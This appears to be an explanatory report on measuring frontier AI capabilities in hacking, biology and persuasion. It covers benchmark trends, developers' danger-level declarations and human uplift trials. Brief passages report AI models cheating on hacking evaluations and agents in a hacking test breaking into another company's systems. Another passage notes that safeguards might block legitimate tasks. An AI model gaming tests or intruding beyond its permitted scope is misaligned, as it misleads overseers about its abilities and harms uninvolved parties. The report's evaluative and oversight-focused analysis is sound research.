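Cybench tests AI models on tasks from professional capture-the-flag competitions, in which hackers prove they have succeeded by retrieving a hidden string of text. The models get no hints about the intermediate steps. The best score rose from 35% to 82% during 2025, according to Epoch AI.

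OpenAI saw a similar jump in its own capture-the-flag tests, from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to Winsome Marketing's *OpenAI Says Its Models Are Getting Scary Good at Hacking*. Unlike GPT-5, the later model was specialised for coding, so some of the rise may come from that rather than from three months of general progress.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers a longer period. In early 2023, the best models had about an even chance of completing hacking tasks that would take an expert less than ten minutes. By mid-2025, they had the same chance of completing tasks that would take an expert more than an hour. AISI also sorts tasks by the experience they require. Models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 and about half of them by late 2025. In 2025, AISI also tested the first model that could complete tasks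 typically requiring more than ten years' experience.

AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, which replaced its earlier estimate of 8 months, is based on a stricter standard of 80% success. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, so that it can compare older and newer models. Leaving out any single model gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's software tasks give a similar figure, 4.2 months, over about the same period. Because the two organisations used different tasks, this agreement makes it less likely that either result comes from an odd choice of tests.

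The weak point is that only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did so for five. In May 2026 AISI could not tell whether these two models marked the start of a faster trend or a one-off jump.

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, simulated company networks where the attacker already has a way in and nobody is defending. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished a 32-step range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. These results are harder to dismiss as puzzle-solving because the model had to plan and carry out a whole attack.

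Two later findings make the trend harder to interpret. In summer 2026, AISI reported that raising the limit on computing changes how fast the best models appear to improve. It also found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, which can give a model credit for an ability it does not have.

On 5 November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Cyber* announced the model of that name, a version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI tuned for security work and rated "Critical", the highest danger level in its framework. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model reproduced 1,724 flaws in Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, and produced working exploits (programs that use a flaw to break in) for 948 of them. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced 166 with the same supporting software.

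The exploits gave administrator-level access, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026). They were local, so an attacker would already need some access to the machine. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* puts the cost of the run at $1.2 million, which is just under $1,300 per exploited flaw, with a patch for each.

GPT-5.6 Sol was a general model, however, so GPT-5.6 Cyber is a closer comparison for GPT-6 Cyber. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a given flaw, GPT-5.6 Cyber scored 32.1% and GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, about 1.5 times as high. The advance looks large either way, but how large depends on the test and the older model chosen.

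CyberMaterial reported that GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% on a test called ExploitGym in June 2026. Its successor scored lower, at 32.1%. OpenAI may have changed the test or the conditions, so the safest comparisons are between scores from the same announcement.

### How long until a given task length

The earlier formula for reaching a danger line works for task length too, with *t* as the wait and *d* as the doubling time:

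*t* = *d* × log₂(target length / current length)

AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, succeeded 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Eight hours, or 480 minutes, is 30 times as long, so models would need about 4.9 doublings (log₂ 30) from that point to reach it.

- With a doubling time of 8 months, the wait is about 39 months, until around the start of 2029.
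- With a doubling time of 4.7 months, it is about 23 months, until late summer 2027.

Both estimates now look far too slow. By May 2026, eight months later, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were completing nearly all of AISI's tasks of that length. Taken literally, that is a doubling every seven weeks. The real pace was probably slower, because there were only six tasks and Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best hacking model of its day, but anyone who had planned for 2029 would still have been unprepared.

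The wait depends more on the doubling time than on the starting horizon. If Sonnet 4.5's true horizon had been 32 minutes, the wait would have been one doubling shorter, or 4.7 months on the faster trend. Changing the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 shortens the wait by 16 months.

### Biology questions and biological design

In April 2025, Jasper Götting, Pedro Medeiros and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions. A typical question describes an experiment that has gone wrong, often with a picture, and lists several statements about it. An answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Expert virologists averaged a little over 20% on questions in their own specialities, even with internet access.

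OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, outperforming 94% of experts. Models had therefore surpassed expert virologists on the test by April 2025 at the latest. Later models have scored higher, including Beam at 52%.

Models reached expert level sooner on wider biological knowledge. People with PhDs or similar experience score 38% on AISI's set of more than 280 open-ended biology questions. In 2022 the best models scored about 40% below these experts, which works out to roughly 23%. They passed the experts at the beginning of 2024, and by 2025 they scored about 60% above them, or roughly 61%.

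AISI also asks models to write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for laboratory work, and marks them out of ten. A protocol that scores below five lacks something essential and would not work. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024, and AISI confirmed in a laboratory that some of them were feasible. Models did less well at carrying out long biological tasks themselves, even on a computer. In 2025 they could find the DNA sequences needed to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but struggled to finish the design.

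Specialists have meanwhile used AI to design viruses and proteins that worked in the laboratory. In a study first released in September 2025, Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues used models trained on DNA to design whole genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They built and tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. General-purpose models have also begun to do this kind of work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory evidence that proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs could bind to five different targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News, and specialised models helped to supply sequences and choose candidates.

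These projects are better evidence than any quiz score that AI can help experts, because the results worked in a laboratory. But both depended on people who could build and test many designs, most of which failed. Neither measured uplift, meaning how much better the specialists did than they would have with older tools. They are even weaker evidence of what a novice could do.

### Comparing the scores

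How many points a given improvement adds to a test score depends on how hard the questions are for the models taking the test. During 2025 the best Cybench score rose by 47 points and the best SWE-bench Verified score by nine, but that doesn't mean AI was improving five times as fast at hacking as at coding.

Applying METR's curve, with β set to 1, to two imaginary tests shows why. One test is made up of one-hour tasks and the other of 16-hour tasks.

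| Model's 50% time horizon | Score on one-hour tasks | Score on 16-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 33% | 3% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 6% |
| 2 hours | 67% | 11% |
| 4 hours | 80% | 20% |

The model improves eightfold in both columns, but its score rises 47 points on one test and 17 on the other. If it kept improving, scores on one-hour tasks would level off while scores on 16-hour tasks rose sharply.

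The score that counts as expert level also varies between tests. A model that scored 30% would be well ahead of the specialists on the Virology Capabilities Test but well behind them on AISI's biology questions. In biology, "expert level" usually means beating the average score of a group of experts, while AISI's expert-level hacking tasks normally require a decade of experience.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI ability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. Scores may show that one model is better than another without showing how much better. Fithian's finding suggests that time horizons have the same problem to some degree.

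### Why biology passed the experts first

Part of the explanation is that most biology tests require a single answer. A virologist who is excellent on one family of viruses may know little about another, while a model has been trained on far more of the literature than any one person could read. That breadth helps a great deal on tests that don't require keeping an experiment on track for three weeks.

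Small mistakes matter much more in a long hacking task. Suppose a task has *n* steps, the model completes each with probability *p*, and one failed step fails the whole task. The model's chance of finishing is then *pⁿ*. On a 32-step task, it finishes 19% of the time if it gets each step right 95% of the time, and 72% of the time if it gets each step right 99% of the time. The same improvement raises the longest task it can finish more than half the time from 13 steps to 68.

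On a quiz of single questions, the same improvement would add just four points. Real agents can notice mistakes and try again, so the arithmetic is only a rough guide, but it shows that task length can grow quickly even when the underlying skill improves modestly. Developers can also train models directly on coding and hacking tasks because a computer can check the results.

Biology has no series of task-length measurements comparable to AISI's. Researchers could in principle time experts on laboratory projects and give AI the same projects, but today's chatbots can't do physical lab work, and checking a single result can take weeks.

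### When tests run out

Once models get nearly everything right, a test can no longer show which is best or how quickly they are improving, though it can still show that they are at least good enough to pass. Models have nearly reached this point on AISI's hacking tasks. If AISI removes the limit on tokens, they succeed so often that it cannot calculate a time horizon.

Harder tests fix this for a while, but they take a lot of experts' time. Each measurement of how long people need for a week-long task takes an expert a week, and several experts should do each task. AISI has timed people on only a little over a third of its hacking tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. The human side of the comparison becomes less reliable as tasks get longer, which is when it matters most.

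### Persuasion

Persuasion has no series of test scores comparable to those for hacking and software. AISI reports that models have become more persuasive, and in December 2025 it published a large study in *Science*. But a computer can't check whether a model has changed someone's mind. Researchers have to recruit people for each new model and measure their opinions, and the result depends on who the participants are and what the conversation is about. A model that shifts people's views on an obscure planning rule may have little effect on their views about abortion.

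Companies also have less reason to publish regular persuasion scores. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk categories in its safety framework in April 2025. Altman's prediction of superhuman persuasion therefore can't be checked against a trend line.

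## The danger levels that developers declared

Developers use safety frameworks to decide whether to release a model, because a test score, such as 52% in virology, doesn't settle that question. The frameworks list the capabilities to watch, the levels that count as dangerous, and what the developer must do when a model reaches one. Each declaration that a model has reached a level is dated, so the declarations are another record of which capability came first. Developers first declared that a model had reached the lower level in biology, in mid-2025, and the higher level in hacking, in September 2026.

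### How a safety framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the easiest framework for comparing hazards because it uses the same two levels, High and Critical, for each. It covers only harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability if it could plausibly lead to such a harm and if tests can measure how close models have come. The harm must also be one that nobody could have caused in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

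Three categories met these conditions in April 2025: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to speed up AI research. A model reaches High when it makes an existing danger significantly worse, and Critical when it creates a new kind of danger "with no ready precedent".

OpenAI decides on a level in stages:

1. It runs automated tests on each new frontier model. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chose beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached the level.
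2. If the results leave doubt, it can commission slower studies, such as laboratory trials or assessments by outside experts.
3. A panel of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation.
4. Senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

When a model scores above the threshold, the panel also considers how good the tests are and whatever else it knows about the model before deciding.

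Before OpenAI releases a model rated High, it must strengthen the model's security and stop malicious users from getting dangerous help, for example by training the model to refuse and monitoring its use. If the model is rated High in hacking, OpenAI must also guard against the model itself misbehaving when staff use it on a large scale. OpenAI had no finished list of safeguards for Critical models in 2025, and it committed to halting further development until it had specified them.

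*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The critique points out that OpenAI had not worked out how it would respond to Critical models and wrote almost nothing about the tests it would use. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its protections if another developer releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change, judge that the overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the other developer.

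### What High and Critical mean

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| **Biology and chemistry** | The model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats | The model enables an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or uses laboratory equipment to make a biological threat from start to finish by itself |
| **Hacking** | The model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal |

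A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the field, and counterfactual assistance is help beyond what novices could have got from the tools of 2021. Hardened systems have extra defences against attack.

OpenAI's High level for biology describes what a model enables a person to do. To be sure that a model has reached it, researchers would have to watch novices work in a laboratory, as Hong and colleagues did. Both hacking levels mostly describe what a model can do unaided, which OpenAI can test by giving it a computer and a target. OpenAI can therefore usually confirm a High rating for hacking much sooner than one for biology, and models with these two ratings need not be equally dangerous.

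Even within hacking, the boundary between High and Critical is hazy. In December 2025 OpenAI restated High as the ability to "develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems", or to give meaningful help with stealthy intrusions into companies and industrial plants. (A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.) A model that could develop such exploits would already meet much of the definition of Critical. The remaining differences would be how many systems it could break and how much human help it needed.

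### The order of the declarations

Anthropic was the first developer to act, releasing Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with safeguards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. These safeguards are part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), one of Anthropic's levels of protection. Anthropic requires them when a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons and use them, but it applied them to Opus 4 as a precaution. Its policy at the time committed it only to monitoring hacking ability and set no formal danger level for it, so hacking could not have been the first danger Anthropic declared, however good Claude was at it.

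OpenAI's declarations allow a fairer comparison, since it had levels for both.

| Date | Model | Level | What the developer believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | ASL-3 safeguards for CBRN | Could not rule it out |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | High in biology | No definitive evidence |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | High in hacking | No definitive evidence |
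| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Critical in hacking | The model met it |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | High in self-improvement | The model met it |

ChatGPT agent could browse the web, run code and carry out research over many steps. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that it had chosen to be cautious. The company gave much the same explanation the following February for GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programmers and its first at the High level for hacking.

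Biology reached High at OpenAI a little under seven months before hacking did. Hacking then took about another seven months to reach Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra as the first model the company had placed at that level. Two days later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rated the same model High in biology and below High in self-improvement, so hacking reached Critical before biology did.

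Self-improvement was the next category to change level. High in this category means that a model helps OpenAI as much as giving each of its researchers a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached that level in November, while the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did not. Both remained at Critical for hacking and High for biology. OpenAI described GPT-6.2 Astra as its first released model at High in self-improvement, so an unreleased model may have reached that level earlier.

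### How OpenAI reached its verdict on Astra

OpenAI took a little over three weeks to settle on the Critical rating. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before, after a few days of internal tests, that it "cannot rule out" Critical hacking abilities in Astra. Under the standard it used for the earlier High ratings, OpenAI could have declared the level reached that day. Instead it gathered more evidence, and on 1 September it wrote that it believed Astra met the definition. The definition's wording had barely changed since April 2025, so OpenAI had not loosened it to fit the model.

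The most direct evidence came from attacks on real software. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, some standard tools and a goal, but no ideas or direction for its research. The model could divide its work among up to 64 helper agents. After 29 hours it had found several unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's protections. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the defences that ordinary users have, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test on a hardened operating system, Astra went from an ordinary account to full control of the machine within 12 hours.

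This is impressive, but the definition refers to many hardened critical systems and to flaws of all severity levels. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, reported that the model found serious unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. The two sets of results don't strictly conflict, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning and the targets differed. A cautious assessor could call Astra Critical on this evidence, while one who read the definition more strictly could have waited until Astra had broken into more systems.

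In response to the rating, OpenAI encrypted saved copies of Astra, isolated them more strictly, and monitored the model's reasoning and actions whenever it used tools. The company also began requiring tests of the model's behaviour before staff could use it. At release, it limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI had warned the safeguards might block legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

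OpenAI described a partial pause in development. It had stopped some frontier training for two weeks after agents taking a hacking test broke into another company's systems, and then continued with smaller-scale work under tighter controls. On 28 August, four days before it announced the Critical rating, it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. OpenAI had committed in 2025 to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it says the new requirements were in place by that date in August. Outsiders can't easily judge whether they were adequate, because the framework let OpenAI define the standard.

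### How much a declaration proves

The High ratings of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex, like Anthropic's step with Opus 4, followed a cautious rule under which a developer treats a model as above the line unless it can show that the model is below it. This is a sensible safety policy, but it makes the date of a declaration depend on the tests as much as on the model. Models outscored experts on biology tests early, so developers couldn't cite those scores as reassurance. A cautious developer would therefore have declared the danger level in biology early whether or not its models were much use to a would-be attacker.

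OpenAI gave Astra a High rating for biology in September 2026. It began the system card's section on dangerous capabilities by writing that Astra "reaches" High. Later in the section, it explained that it was treating the model as High as a precaution, because Astra had passed the indicative thresholds on three of four tests.

One of the three tests contains 60 multiple-choice questions about practical know-how in making biological weapons. Astra scored 63%, below the threshold of 80%, but it had refused to answer many of the questions. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to avoid underestimating what the model knows, and this raised the score to 90%, above the threshold. The adjustment is reasonable for an upper limit, because an attacker might coax out knowledge that a refusal hides, but the adjusted score is weak evidence of how much Astra actually knew. In the test that Astra failed,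 it had to correct errors in published laboratory procedures. It scored 45% even after the same adjustment, below the threshold of 54%.

OpenAI was considering retiring two of the tests that Astra passed, because they have become too easy for models. It also wrote that laboratory studies of how much models help people might eventually change its conclusion. More than a year after its first High rating in biology, OpenAI was still treating its newest model as High without having established that the model belonged in that category.

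OpenAI's judgement that Astra was below Critical in biology is no firmer. OpenAI had just dropped two of its three tests for that level and added three new ones. Astra fell short on all four tests in the revised set, but the thresholds were provisional, and OpenAI had set most of them with the help of a survey of 14 outside experts. The tests are also indirect. In one, the model predicts which bat coronaviruses can enter the cells of various mammals, which is very different from designing a virus. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, doubted that the next models deserved a Critical rating in biology but was "not so confident that they don't".

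Which capability came first at OpenAI depends on the standard of proof. Biology came first, in July 2025, if a precautionary declaration counts. If the company must believe that the model actually reached the threshold, hacking came first, by September 2026 at the latest, when biology was still rated High only as a precaution. The second standard favors hacking, which is much easier to confirm. OpenAI saw Astra break a browser and an operating system in about two days of computer time, but it could not have observed a novice making a virus that quickly.

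Developers' motives cast some doubt on their declarations, because a company could gain from either overstating or understating the danger. British officials had warned in 2023 that AI companies benefit when people think their products are powerful, and calling a model dangerous implies that it is powerful. But the Critical rating also delayed Astra, annoyed some legitimate users and restricted what OpenAI could sell, so a company might equally be tempted to find that its model fell just short of that level.

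### Persuasion loses its level

OpenAI once had danger levels for persuasion too. In December 2023, two months after Altman's post about superhuman persuasion, it published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which tracked persuasion alongside hacking, CBRN weapons and model autonomy. Each category had four levels, from Low to Critical. Mowshowitz recalls in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that a model would have been rated Critical if its content could convince almost anyone to act on a belief contrary to their own interests.

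Persuasion arguably came first on this older scale. In August 2024, OpenAI rated its model GPT-4o Medium in persuasion and Low in the other three categories. A model rated Medium could still be released, and in 2025 OpenAI abolished the Low and Medium levels because they had not affected its decisions in practice.

OpenAI dropped persuasion as a tracked category in the same revision, on 15 April 2025. It said that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as laws and technical standards for showing where a picture or text came from, and that the risks did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion by forbidding the use of its products for political campaigning and by investigating influence operations.

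The second reason follows fairly directly from the conditions for tracking a capability. A bioweapon could kill thousands of people in weeks, whereas propaganda usually works slowly, and it is hard to say how many deaths it caused. The first reason is weaker. Mowshowitz accepts that persuasion calls for a response from society but argues that this "does not get OpenAI off the hook". Biological weapons also need a response from society, including vaccines and the screening of DNA orders, and OpenAI still tracks that risk.

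Since the change, OpenAI's framework has had no danger level for persuasion, so Astra's ratings would be the same whether it was far more persuasive than GPT-4o or no more persuasive. The lack of a declaration is therefore not evidence that the early warnings about persuasion were wrong.

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI's revision, Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation to its own framework. The level covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, likely causing severe harm. Google thus treated large-scale manipulation as a severe harm that a developer can at least try to define, which OpenAI had declined to do.

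### The June 2026 withdrawal

Developers' frameworks are voluntary. On 12 June 2026, however, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The department's legal basis was export controls, which are rules on who may receive sensitive technology. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

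Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice, even though an executive order of the same month disclaimed any licensing requirement. The withdrawal is good evidence that the government considered the models sensitive, but not of which capability became dangerous first, because export controls restrict where a technology may go and don't assign a model a danger level in biology or hacking.

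## Trials with human participants in biology and persuasion

When developers rate a model as dangerous, they usually test the model alone and estimate from the results how much it would help a person. Researchers can measure that help more directly by giving AI to some people but not others and comparing their results. On this evidence, the early warnings about persuasion have held up better than those about biology. Chatbots shifted people's political opinions by several points in large experiments, whereas a trial with 153 novices found no clear sign that AI helped them produce a virus in a laboratory.

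Both findings are narrower than they sound, because persuasion researchers pay participants to read what the chatbot writes, and the novices in the laboratory used models that are now more than a year old.

### The first studies of attack planning

RAND and OpenAI each published a controlled study in January 2024, six months after Amodei's testimony. RAND asked small teams to play attackers planning a biological attack, some with the internet alone and some with a language model as well. Experts then judged whether the plans could work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAND had 15 teams and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups (p = 0.64).

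A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the AI had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. A value of 0.64 is no evidence that the models helped. But with only 15 teams, RAND's study could have missed anything short of a very large effect.

OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave half of each group a research version of GPT-4. Access to the model raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by an average of 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. If the gap between biologists and students is real, a trial of novices will miss many of the people AI helps most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* plausibly suggests that people with some training benefit more because they can ask more precise questions and tell when an answer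 is wrong.

Nobody in either study had to make a plan work.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site ran the trial that Hong and colleagues describe. Earlier public tests of hands-on work had been short or had involved at most ten people. According to METR, this trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year.

Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates. About half studied a biological subject, but none had more than two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. Everyone took a four-hour course on using chatbots, and an independent statistician then assigned them to groups at random. One group could use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. They could also use GPT-5, which came out about two weeks before the trial ended. The other group could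 use the internet with AI tools blocked, though four of its 76 members later admitted to using AI occasionally.

Participants attended 39 four-hour sessions. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, so they had to find their own methods and pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants could attempt each task as often as they liked, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had submitted them.

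Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The results are consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by about two and a half. The trial is good evidence against an enormous effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

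The range is so wide because hardly anyone finished. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of people would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it, and the forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed also expected AI to help a good deal. At the actual completion rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Measures of partial progress give a better picture of the difference between the groups, and most of them favour AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just misses the usual standard for significance (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. Leaving out people who stopped coming could bias this comparison if the AI affected who stayed, but it probably did little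 harm because the numbers left out were similar, 13 from one group and 12 from the other.

The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages recorded across the laboratory tasks. The researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so the estimate is more a hypothesis for the next trial to test than a finding. Still, judging by the whole trial, AI in mid-2025 most likely helped novices a little.

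Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. This makes sense for handling cells, which is easier to copy from a video than from written instructions. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells.

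### Wrong advice or unpractised hands

An obvious explanation for the low completion rate is that the novices lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that British officials had named as a barrier in 2023. The chatbots would then have given sound instructions that the novices could not carry out. The original records of the DNA task seemed to fit this explanation. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 ordered materials and 56 of those appeared to have ordered the right ones, but only 12 went on to complete the task.

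Rodriguez and colleagues went back to the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks and reached a different view. Many people had ordered several pieces of DNA, only some of which were the right ones. In their final attempts, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces and another four used an unsuitable method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 (41%) did.

If all 60 had made the right choices and then succeeded at the same rate, about 25 people would have completed the task, roughly twice as many as did. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab. But choosing the pieces is computer work, where a chatbot should be most useful, and completing this task was the only stage at which the AI group fell behind. Wrong advice from the models was therefore part of the problem, and better models can fix that part.

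Jia, Bostock, Mak and their co-authors go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* and argue that inexperience was never much protection. They have about 60 years of laboratory work between them, and they think the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills. The trial gives them some support, because more than half of the novices without AI learned to grow human cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher.

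Only nine of the 153 participants finished the core tasks, even though Active Site gave participants a working laboratory and the materials, split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of it. A real novice attacker would also have to find a site and suppliers without attracting attention, which neither the trial nor its reanalysis tested.

### Why plans improve more than lab work

AISI found a much larger effect when people only had to write a protocol. The odds of producing a feasible one for recovering a virus were 4.7 times as high for non-experts who used leading models as for a group that had only the internet. The confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 7.9, so the gain was almost certainly real.

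A ratio of odds is easy to misread as a ratio of people. The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, so the same ratio means different things at different starting points:

| Success with the internet alone | Success with 4.7 times the odds |
|---|---|
| 5% | 20% |
| 20% | 54% |
| 50% | 82% |

None of these rows has 4.7 times as many people succeeding, although the first comes close. For comparison, the odds of finishing the core tasks in Active Site's laboratory were 0.78 times as high with AI as without it. Even at the top of the confidence interval, where 2.62 times as many people finish, the odds would be only about three times as high. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between the two results.

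The trials measured different things, and a gain in planning can lead to a much smaller gain in the share of people who complete the work. Suppose AI raises the share of people with a feasible protocol from 20% to 54%, as in the second row. Suppose also that one in ten people with a feasible protocol can carry it out, and nobody without one can. Then 2% of people finish without AI and 5.4% finish with it. In groups the size of Active Site's, that would be one or two people without AI and about four with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

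Writing a protocol also takes only about an afternoon and involves no corrections, whereas laboratory work keeps going wrong for weeks. AI may help with troubleshooting too. AISI's tests suggest that the best models of 2025 gave better advice on failed experiments than specialists did, including, from mid-2025, on problems shown in photographs. AISI reports that in its internal studies, novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed.

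That last pattern did not appear in Active Site's data, and it wouldn't have proved much if it had, because keen participants probably ask more questions and take more care with their experiments. A fairer test would randomly assign some people to receive more training in using the models, as Hong and colleagues suggest for future trials.

### Trials of newer models

Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, ran a much larger planning study on an unnamed model before its release. They recruited 527 people with limited education in the relevant science and asked them to plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Some used a search engine, some used the model, and some planned without the model and then revised their plans with it. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used AI.

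Under the researchers' written rule, a gain was "material" only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the scoring scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans passed, and biology showed the least uplift of the four areas. In 2023 Amodei had named biology as the area he feared most, so for this model and these participants the order was almost the reverse of the one he emphasised. After Amazon added safeguards, the radiological gain fell below the threshold in a repeat test.

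The standard is strict enough to miss smaller gains that might still matter. But the study also shows that the quality of a model's answers is a poor guide to uplift. In 69% of the chemistry plans, experts judged the model's instructions to be at or above the level of an experienced teacher with a doctorate, yet participants planning chemical attacks did not improve enough to meet the standard. A search engine may already supply much of what a good teacher would say, or the participants may not have known how to use the instructions.

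People who already know the field seem to get more out of newer models. In a trial described in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on plans they wrote with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone. Assessors considered none of the plans fully viable. The result fits the pattern in OpenAI's study two years earlier, but both studies covered only plans on paper.

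A more recent trial, from November 2026, provides much less evidence. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes how the developer Reflection asked novices to use either its own model, Beam, or a rival, Kimi K3, to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Assessors checked each plan for 14 elements needed for success. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helped novices, but acknowledged that the sample was small and that one participant's result was an outlier.

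That conclusion is too strong for the design. Every participant had a model, so Reflection could compare Beam with Kimi K3 but could not compare either with the internet. An inconclusive result from a small sample is also very weak evidence of no effect. Laboratory trials would be far more informative, and the company says it has begun them for more capable models.

A repeat of Active Site's trial with late-2026 models would probably find more uplift. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, newer models avoid some of the earlier mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. Coping with such questions may matter more than a higher test score, since novices often ask them. People have also had another year's practice with chatbots.

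But better advice will not necessarily speed up the bench work. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* covers a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that working scientists use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. Until someone repeats the trial, the strongest direct evidence on novices comes from models that developers have since replaced several times. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year, alongside the quicker tests that developers can run on each model.

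### How far chatbots move opinions

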